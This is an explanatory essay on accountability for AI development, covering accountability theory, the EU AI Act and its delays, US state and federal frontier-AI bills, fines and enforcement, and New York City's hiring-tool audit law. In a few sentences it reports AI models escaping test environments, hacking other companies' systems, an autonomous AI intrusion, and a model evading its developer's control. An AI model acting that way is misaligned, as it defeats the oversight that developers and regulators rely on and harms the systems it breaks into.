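# Accountability for AI development: regulation, internal ethics boards and human-in-the-loop oversight

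## What accountability for AI development requires

Accountability for AI development concerns who must answer for what artificial intelligence (AI) systems do, to whom, and with what consequences. These systems now play a part in decisions about loans, medical diagnoses and jobs. The organisation that builds a system (the developer) is often not the one that uses it (the deployer), and the person harmed by a mistake usually belongs to neither. Proposals for holding these organisations accountable follow three broad strategies: binding law, boards inside a company that review its projects, and designs that keep a person in charge of important decisions. Comparing them requires a fairly strict definition of accountability, because almost any company can call itself accountable in the everyday sense.

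### Actor, forum and consequences

Much of the research on algorithms borrows its definition of accountability from public administration. Mark Bovens wrote *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) about the European Union, where critics complained that policy making had expanded beyond the means of holding policy makers to account. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, either of which can be a person or an organisation. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Courts, parliaments, auditors, superiors and journalists can serve as forums. A forum need not be the actor's employer, since courts judge officials they neither appoint nor instruct.

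The definition excludes a company that publishes what it likes, when it likes, because it is under no obligation. It also excludes a statement addressed to everybody, which has no forum because nobody in particular has the standing to reply. Bovens required at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is only volunteering information, though some scholars thought that reporting and debate were enough. The sanction may be a fine, a forced resignation, a ruined reputation or a veto, and a body other than the forum may impose it. Ombudsmen, for example, usually cannot enforce their findings and rely on parliament to do so.

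Accountability in this sense applies after officials have acted, but it also affects what they do beforehand. Officials who expect hard questions adjust their plans, and a parliamentary committee can make a minister justify a position before the minister leaves for a negotiation.

Responsibility, liability and transparency overlap with accountability but differ from it. Responsibility is a moral tie between a person and an outcome, which usually depends on what the person controlled and knew. Liability is a legal burden to pay compensation or suffer punishment; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that writers often confuse it with responsibility. A company that settles a lawsuit may discharge its liability without explaining anything. Transparency makes available the information that forums need, but Bovens points out that it does not guarantee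 scrutiny by any specific forum. The party that answers also need not be the party at fault. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) observes that a corporate officer may have to answer because of rank, ability to explain or ability to pay. Separating answerability from fault is useful where fault is hard to locate, as it often is with AI.

### Why AI strains the relationship

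In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that the spread of computers was eroding accountability, and described four barriers to it: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later reworked the four for machine learning, in which a system derives its behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer writes.

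"Many hands" is the difficulty of finding who is to blame when many people contributed to a result. Even in 1996, companies spread decisions across departments, separate teams wrote separate modules, and programs depended on other programs and on hardware. Machine learning adds more contributors. One group frames the task and gathers data, another chooses a type of model, developers train many versions and keep the one that scores best on some measure, and someone else monitors the system after release. Many projects also start from a general-purpose pre-trained model, which many people at another company helped build. Cooper and colleagues regard the difficulty of tracing a harm through all these contributions as a solvable technical problem.

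In *Accountability in Computer Systems*, Kroll (2020) describes the first launch of the European rocket Ariane 5, in June 1996. Thirty-seven seconds into the flight, a subroutine crashed while converting a number too large for its new format. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself, with direct losses of about $370 million. Programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and project managers could all have exposed the fault beforehand, but no individual or team answered for it directly. Kroll adds that the European Space Agency was still plainly responsible as an organisation, and that it could blame the whole development organisation in ways that changed engineering practice.

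Bovens had described this remedy in general terms. A forum that cannot untangle what he called "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions" can hold the organisation to account as a single actor. It can also call the person at the top to answer for everyone, or judge individuals on their own contributions. He thought individual judgement was the fairest basis for sanctions, though outsiders often find it very hard to establish who contributed what. He was much more doubtful about punishing any member for what the whole organisation did.

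The remaining barriers are mostly excuses. Developers have long presented "bugs" as inevitable, and this excuse now has some statistical credibility. If a tool detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy, its makers can describe any missed case as expected. Using the computer as a scapegoat shifts blame to a thing that cannot bear it. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal role but has no intentions. Under ownership without liability, software companies keep the rights to a product but use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for the damage it does.

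Nissenbaum's barriers mostly make it hard to identify the person who should be held accountable. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that in some cases there is no such person. He held that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they sufficiently control. An ordinary machine's manual specifies how it will behave, so the operator who follows the manual takes responsibility for normal use, and the manufacturer takes responsibility for defects. A machine that goes on learning during use has no such fixed specification. Matthias imagines a lift system in an office tower that adapts to traffic and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach a minimum, but it cannot predict what the lifts will do on a given morning, and errors are part of how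 the system learns. Neither manufacturer nor operator has enough control, so nobody can fairly be blamed. Matthias thought that giving up such machines was unrealistic, and that morality and law would have to deal with the gap.

Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that we have too many people to hold responsible, rather than nobody. His argument relies on answerability, which requires less than blame does. He holds that people must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harms of that type. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver still owes the parents an account of what happened, and would wrong them if he dismissed the death as bad luck. When an autonomous vehicle kills someone, the engineers, testers, interface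 designers, executives and users may all be in a similar position. Questioning all of them would be impractical, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

A defender of Matthias can reply that Kiener has changed the subject and left the gap in blame unfilled. Kiener anticipates this and asks what blame would add once a fair practice of answering existed. For designing institutions, Kiener's argument seems stronger. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires a justification, and whoever decides to release a machine whose behaviour nobody can predict can justify that decision or fail to. Matthias himself allowed in a footnote that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the system without proper warnings. His argument still counts against punishing individual engineers for outcomes they could not have foreseen.

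How much developers can foresee is disputed. Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025), in *Mele's Digital Zygote*, argue that nobody can separate a neural network's foreseeable outputs from its unforeseeable ones, which seems to leave developers responsible for everything or for nothing. They add that if the same is true of human beings, the fault lies with the classical notion of responsibility. Participants in the experiments of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) tended to hold developers causally responsible even when they recognised that the AI had played the leading part. This is evidence of what the public expects, but it doesn't establish whether that expectation is fair.

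### A qualified applicant and a hiring tool

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, one company trains a general-purpose model, and a second company builds on it to make a tool that scores job applications. An employer buys the tool and interviews only high-scoring candidates. A well-qualified applicant gets a low score and a form rejection letter.

The applicant has the best claim to an explanation but is the least able to get one. An applicant can learn almost nothing from a single rejection. If the tool marks down a whole group of people, the pattern appears only in aggregate figures, which the employer or the tool's developer holds. People in this position do sometimes call institutions to account themselves. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes in which affected people, or groups acting for them, made specific demands of those who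 build, use or govern AI. Institutions' responses included denying responsibility, playing down the harm, defending the algorithm, avoiding scrutiny and making concessions to buy time. The study favours well-documented, high-impact disputes, so it is probably a poor guide to what happens to applicants who never learn that a tool was involved.

The employer is the easiest party to hold accountable because it chose the tool, set the cut-off score and could have read the application. A court or regulator could reasonably ask it to justify these decisions. The employer can respond that the score came from software whose training it never saw, which is true to some extent but also partly an excuse.

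The tool's developer knows how it tested the product and what the error rates were. It can argue that every such tool makes some errors, that the employer set the cut-off, and that the contract limits its liability. The company that made the general-purpose model can add that it never designed the model for hiring. On Kiener's account, the employer and both companies may have to answer, because he counts discrimination by a hiring algorithm among the harms that those who develop and use AI must guard against. But unless someone settles beforehand who answers for which part and to whom, each has a plausible reason to refer the applicant to another.

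### Three strategies and their forums

Under binding law, the forum is a public body, either a regulator or a court. Legislators can attach duties to building or using certain systems before any harm occurs, as the European Union's AI Act does for hiring tools. Afterwards, authorities can investigate and fine companies, and courts can award damages. Bovens would classify the rules alone as a form of control. They produce accountability once a company must explain its compliance to a body that can impose a penalty.

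An internal board puts the forum inside the company. Executives or a project team present their plans to it, typically before release, and it can also examine what went wrong after an incident. In the hiring case, a board at the tool's developer could have asked for error rates across groups of applicants before the first sale, though the applicants themselves would have had no part in the review. A veto is a consequence in Bovens's sense, so a board whose decisions bind the company can itself be a forum, whereas an advisory board depends on someone else to act on its opinion.

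Human oversight applies to individual decisions, and its forms differ in when a person can intervene. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. In hiring, for example, a recruiter must confirm each rejection, so the check comes before any harm. With a human on the loop, the system sends rejections by itself while a recruiter watches and can step in, perhaps after some letters have gone out. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or interrupt individual decisions, and any review happens later.

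The recruiter here is a control rather than a forum. Bovens uses "control" for every means of directing conduct, including orders and financial incentives, and reserves "accountability" for arrangements in which an actor explains itself to a forum. The software is a poor candidate for the actor because, as Kun (2025) argues in *Can AI be Accountable?*, people often cannot question today's AI, let alone sanction it. Accountability begins when the recruiter or the employer has to answer for the quality of the review to a manager, a regulator or a court. That forum usually acts after the event, although the review came before it. Where nobody answers for the review, a click on "confirm" may reflect little more than automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The recruiter can also become a convenient person to blame. Kroll notes that people often blame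 accidents in autonomous systems on "human error" when the human had little meaningful control.

### Five tests

The definition and the difficulties above suggest five tests for any of these arrangements.

- Access to information: can the forum find out what happened without depending on the actor's goodwill? Records matter most here, because they allow an actor to give an account at all, as *Accountability Capture* (2025) explains. A forum that sees only what the company selects is not much better off than the rejected applicant.
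- Independence: can the forum reach an unwelcome judgement without putting its budget, or its members' jobs, at risk? Formal separation helps, but a body outside the company may still depend on it for money or expertise.
- Power to stop: can the forum block a release or halt a system already in use? This differs from the power to punish, since a fine comes after the damage.
- Consequences for the actor: does the organisation or person who made the decision lose anything when the judgement goes against them? A penalty on paper may not be enough. Pi and colleagues cite Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that has not complied with fines under European data protection law and has no establishment or assets in the EU.
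- Ability to keep up: can the forum, or the reviewer, match the speed and scale of the system? Matthias thought human supervision impossible where a machine has better information than its supervisor, or reacts too fast across too many variables. He also saw an economic trap. A remote clinic uses a machine to diagnose lung cancer because it has no pathologist, so a rule that a pathologist must check every result would defeat the purpose of the machine. Institutions can fail this test as well as individuals: a regulator may spend two years on a case about a product that its developer replaces every few months.

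## The case for regulation

Legislators can decide in advance what each company in the hiring example is accountable for, without needing the companies' consent. Supporters of regulation consider this its main advantage over the alternatives.

### The argument for binding law

In November 2026, three members of the US House of Representatives outlined a bill on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. One of the members, Sara Jacobs, said that "no industry gets to police itself" and complained that these companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

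Much of the case for regulation rests on competition. Suppose two companies are about to release similar models, and one discovers a fault that would take three months to fix. If it waits, its rival wins the customers, and the public may be exposed to a similar fault anyway. A voluntary promise therefore puts the company that keeps it at a disadvantage. A legal duty applies to both companies, so the careful one loses less by being careful. This may be partly why developers sometimes ask for regulation. Senator Adam Schiff wrote that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring" for it, and in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) he called for a law that would put independent monitors inside all of them.

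Regulation also applies to companies that would never accept oversight voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act covers any provider that puts a system or model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. A company with no assets in Europe can ignore a fine, as Clearview AI did, but a company that wants European customers has more to lose.

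Regulation also gives rights to people outside the company. Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the rules can complain to a national authority. A person seriously affected by a high-risk system can demand that the deployer explain the system's role in the decision. The rejected applicant could use both rights without relying on the employer's goodwill.

Regulation also creates what Bovens calls the possibility of a sanction. A company that breaks a statute can face a fine, a court order or the loss of a market. By contrast, it can drop a voluntary policy whenever the policy becomes inconvenient, usually with nothing worse than bad publicity.

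Schiff also points to social media companies, which Congress left to regulate themselves for a decade, with a result he regards as a failure. This is fair evidence that self-regulation can fail for a long time before anyone acts, but weaker evidence that a law would have succeeded, since Congress never passed such a law.

### Cost, delay, ageing rules and capture

To comply with regulation, a company has to pay lawyers, testers and people to write documentation, and a large company can spread these costs over far more sales than a start-up can. A demanding law may therefore protect the biggest companies from competition. Legislators usually respond by exempting smaller companies. In a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a supporter of one federal bill praised it for covering only developers that spend substantial amounts on AI research, which would leave smaller firms free to build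 products.

Exempting small companies works well for frontier models, which few companies can afford to train. It works less well for hiring tools, because a tool from a vendor with twenty employees can reject as many qualified applicants as one from a vendor with twenty thousand. The EU has instead kept the duties for small companies but reduced their paperwork and fines.

Legislatures are also slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its rules for hiring tools will apply from December 2027. In the United States, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus in Congress that month, with President Trump still opposed to regulation. The FRONTIER Act went from discussion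 draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress on anything, but passing a bill is harder than introducing one. Legislators need not pass a new law for every new model, however. They can create a regulator once and give it standing powers to deal with whatever companies release.

Even a law passed promptly can go out of date. SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models above a fixed threshold of computing power. A Carnegie Endowment survey of state AI bills (2025) reports critics' warnings that the threshold would eventually catch routine models while missing smaller ones that reached dangerous capabilities through more efficient training. A regulator could update the threshold, but according to a second Carnegie Endowment paper (2025), even that would likely be difficult. The paper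 proposes regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models instead of the models, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. Such a rule wouldn't need rewriting whenever training methods change, but it would miss a small company that made a surprising advance.

The most troubling objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2026 *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic, a frontier developer, had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* (Tom's Hardware) reported that the draft would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion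 in damage were at stake, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model.

Hashim is a critic of the draft, and the episode shows only that a company tried to shape a law, which companies in every industry do. Supporters of regulation can answer that a company writes the whole of a voluntary policy, while a bill at least has to survive public scrutiny by its opponents. They can also spread enforcement among a federal agency, several state attorneys general and the courts, which an industry will find harder to capture than a single regulator. This requires federal law to leave the states their powers.

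### How the EU AI Act works

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Most of them fall on deployers and on providers, the Act's term for developers that put a system or model on the market under their own name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text. The Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The second exemption matters for frontier developers because they may use a powerful model internally for months before they sell it.

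A company working out its duties under the EU AI Act would start with Article 5, which since February 2025 has banned AI systems that manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm or that exploit vulnerabilities such as age and disability. It also bans social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment and the building of facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet. Software may not infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and police may use live facial recognition in public only in narrow cases.

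Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026, one on AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a provider can break these bans without intending to, if such output was a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the provider had not taken adequate technical precautions.

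If no ban applies, the company must find out whether its system is high-risk. Some systems qualify because they are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts. Others qualify because their use is listed in Annex III of the Act. These uses include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment (such as filtering job applications), access to credit and other essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts.

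The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout the system's life and examine the training data for possible bias. It must write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give deployers usable instructions and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and security. Article 14 also requires that a person be able to oversee the system. Before selling the system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets all these requirements. The provider must then register the system in an EU database, monitor it in use and report serious incidents. The employer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep the logs and tell applicants that it is using the tool on them.

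For hiring tools and most other Annex III systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. This keeps costs down and saves the authorities from a backlog of applications. But an independent reviewer might not examine the system until someone complains or something goes wrong, so the documentation and logs have to be good enough for an investigator to reconstruct what happened.

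Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. In the hiring example, the underlying model's provider would have had to tell the tool's developer what the model could and could not do, which would have made it harder for the two companies to blame each other.

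The Act places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the Commission but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can designate other models and amend the threshold, which partly answers the objection that such numbers go out of date. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. According to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, most of these providers have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out ways to comply.

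### The Commission's powers and the size of a fine

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models could not be enforced until 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply, when the Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained formal powers over the providers of these models. According to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, order the provider to correct a problem or reduce a risk, and impose fines. In serious cases, it can have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that refusing a request for information is enough to incur a fine. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

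The maximum fine for the provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and below that point the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is.

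Breaches of the high-risk duties carry the same two figures, but for these breaches the Act applies the lower one to small companies. The 2026 amendments extended this relief to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. A hiring-tool developer of that size with a turnover of €100 million would risk a fine of at most €3 million. The Act's highest fines, up to 7% of turnover or €35 million, are for banned practices.

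A €300 million fine might not deter a company with annual revenue of €10 billion. The fine equals about eleven days of revenue, and a company with close competitors might gain more than that by releasing a model early. An order to withdraw the model would probably be a stronger deterrent, because the company would lose both its sales and its lead over competitors.

The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves the Office's formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. A regulator that needs companies' cooperation to understand their models has good reason to start this way, but the approach can also look like reluctance. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained that Europe had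 responded with silence to an autonomous AI intrusion in July 2026. How much the Office can do also depends on its staffing.

### The delay to the high-risk rules

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. The rules will now apply to hiring tools and other Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the law, puts the delays at 16 and 12 months and notes that the Omnibus rolled back nothing already in force. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the postponement does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

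The best argument for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy without giving a figure. European standards bodies are supposed to turn such phrases into specifications, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Without the standards, the developer of a hiring tool would have had to guess what the law required, and each national authority would have had to decide whether the guess was right. Orrick says that problems with the standards helped drive the postponement. In *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, the Slovenian regulator AKOS says the Commission had the broader aim of reducing administrative burdens and making the EU more competitive.

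The delay harms people like the rejected applicant, who has a right to an explanation only if the employer used a high-risk system. Because the Omnibus also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, that right will probably be of little use before December 2027. Critics can also object that legislators have rewarded lateness. Legislators may find it easier to move the deadline again now that they have done so once.

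A system that reaches the market before the new date of December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its provider significantly changes the design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A developer therefore has a reason to sell its hiring tool before the deadline and then leave the design alone, even if a redesign would improve it. This exemption is harder to defend than the delay itself. A lack of standards can justify the delay, but the exemption can continue long after the standards arrive.

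The Commission had proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards were available. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, rejected this and chose fixed dates. Companies and applicants now know when the duties begin, and slow work on standards can't postpone them automatically. However, the duties may begin before the standards exist.

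The Omnibus also strengthened enforcement in places. When one company or corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, the AI Office now generally supervises the system as well, and can inspect premises and impose periodic penalty payments. Without this change, a company selling a chatbot built on its own model might have dealt with one authority about the model and several others about the chatbot.

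### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 is much narrower. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

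The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* quotes the law's threshold for catastrophic risk as "serious injury to more than 50 people" or $1 billion in damages. Such a disaster could happen in several ways, including a model evading its developer's control. A biased hiring tool falls far below this threshold, so a rejected applicant would have to rely on discrimination law.

Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, that is 0.01% of annual revenue, compared with the EU's ceiling of 3%. Another weakness is that developers write the frameworks they must follow, so a company that makes precise promises is easier to catch in a violation than one that makes vague promises. Publishing the frameworks partly offsets this, since journalists, customers and rivals can compare them and ask why one company's is so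 thin.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

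Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It endorses mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of consensus on publishing safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation.

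### The federal bills, and whether they override the states

Congress has enacted no general law on frontier AI, but by early December 2026 it had three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who tests the models and what a developer must do before release.

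| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Trahan's original Republican co-lead is not formally on the revised bill |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release | Introduced on 3 December |
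| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external use | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models grow in capability and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Its emergency power to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. That delay is a serious flaw in a bill meant to keep up with fast progress, though a new regulator could hardly recruit evaluators and write standards much sooner.

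The bills' treatment of state law has changed a great deal within six months. In June a bipartisan group of House members published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws on the training, evaluation and release of frontier models for three years, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. DLA Piper thought this could reach all three state frontier laws (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The original FRONTIER Act, which came out of that draft in July, also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies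 and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

None of the three December bills has passed, and none would override stronger state laws. No Act of Congress currently overrides SB 53 or its counterparts in New York and Illinois. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

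The argument for a single national rule has some merit because a developer trains one model for the whole country and can't easily build a separate version for each state. But state laws are currently similar enough that a company can comply with them using much the same documents. The case for overriding them would be stronger if states began to set conflicting technical requirements.

Meanwhile the White House has acted without Congress. In June it set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Hashim and colleagues write that by December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. They add that the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, would in effect formalise what the administration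 was already doing. If the Act passed, a president could no longer abandon the practice at will, because only Congress can repeal a statute.

### Disclosure, approval and liability

These laws and bills use three main legal tools, which require companies to disclose what they do, obtain approval before release, or pay for harm afterwards. Each tool requires a public body to do different work.

Disclosure is the easiest form of regulation to administer because a state can start without knowing how to make a model safe. It needs staff who can read the frameworks and incident reports and notice when something is missing, and lawyers who can prove that a company made a false statement or broke its own rules. But most of the evidence comes from the company. An attorney general cannot easily check a developer's claim that it tested its model thoroughly, unless an employee, an auditor or an accident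 reveals otherwise. Disclosure also gives the state no power to stop a release that a company has honestly described as risky.

Approval before release provides that power and demands the most from a regulator, which has to decide which tests matter, what counts as passing, and how much an approved model can change before it needs approval again. The science may not be ready. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a blueprint for federal rules from OpenAI, another frontier developer, and found that its severe-risk evaluations, comparable reports and third-party audits all relied on methods that did not yet exist. A regulator without good tests could block harmless models or approve dangerous ones. Approving a dangerous model could be worse than having no approval process, because the company could cite the approval when something went wrong.

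The choice of tester also matters. Independent verification organisations can recruit specialists more freely than a government department, but they may hesitate to fail a developer if developers pay them and can take their business elsewhere. Government evaluators inside a company don't depend on it for fees, but they get much of their information from it and may hope to work there one day.

Liability applies only after harm, so a court does not have to predict anything. It examines one event and can make the company hand over internal documents. The court needs a defendant, a legal standard and proof that the system caused the damage. Two of Nissenbaum's barriers, many hands and ownership without liability, make all three harder to establish. Strict liability helps because the victim does not have to show that anyone was careless. It also partly avoids Matthias's problem, since a company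 can owe compensation for behaviour that nobody could have predicted, without anyone being blamed.

Legislators in the US and the EU are trying to make it easier to bring liability claims over AI. In the US, Trahan's CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not lost opportunities such as a missed job interview.

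Liability is suited to harms that have an identifiable victim and a defendant who can pay. It protects poorly against a catastrophe that would cost more than the developer is worth, because a company cannot pay damages beyond its assets. The case for requiring approval before sale is strongest for that kind of harm, even if the tests are imperfect. It is much weaker for a job applicant rejected by a hiring tool, since a regulator could hardly examine every such tool. A right to see the evidence and sue would probably help the applicant more.

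## Whether regulators can enforce AI law

Large fines on paper have little effect on a company that never expects to pay one. Economists since Gary Becker, who wrote about crime and punishment in 1968, have analysed this problem with a simple condition. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

*p* × *F* > *g*

where *p* is the chance of a sanction, *F* is what the sanction would cost the company and *g* is what the company gains by breaking the rule. If skipping a safety test saves €100,000, a €1 million fine is a deterrent only when the chance of paying it is above 10%.

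Better detection can't make up for a fine that is smaller than the gain from the violation. Under SB 53's $1 million cap, a developer that expected to earn $30 million from a single violation would still profit even if California were certain to catch it. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the EU's maximum fine is €300 million, which would outweigh a gain of €30 million once the chance of detection passed 10%, provided that the Commission imposed the maximum.

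Real companies are less calculating than this. Some obey a law because it is the law, or because a scandal would harm them more than the fine. Legislators can set *F* by statute, but *p* depends on whether a public body can detect a breach, prove it and is willing to act.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced since July 2023, provides more than three years of evidence about *p*. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use an automated tool to make hiring or promotion decisions unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

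The auditor, who must be independent, compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

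Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, although the law does not specify whether each system, applicant or job posting counts as a separate violation. An employer that estimated a 1% chance of paying that maximum would expect to pay $5,475, and might well save more than that by not commissioning an audit.

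This law deters employers least when their tools most need attention. An employer with good ratios loses little by publishing them, but one with a ratio of 0.6 would give evidence to federal regulators and to rejected applicants' lawyers, whose cases can cost far more than the city's penalties.

### What researchers found on employers' websites

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker might, for up to half an hour per employer. The team confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so about 5% of the employers had visibly published an audit and 3% a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had visibly published an audit and 12 a notice.

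The study does not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have emailed their notices to applicants or put the audit on a page that the students missed. The sample also consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants.

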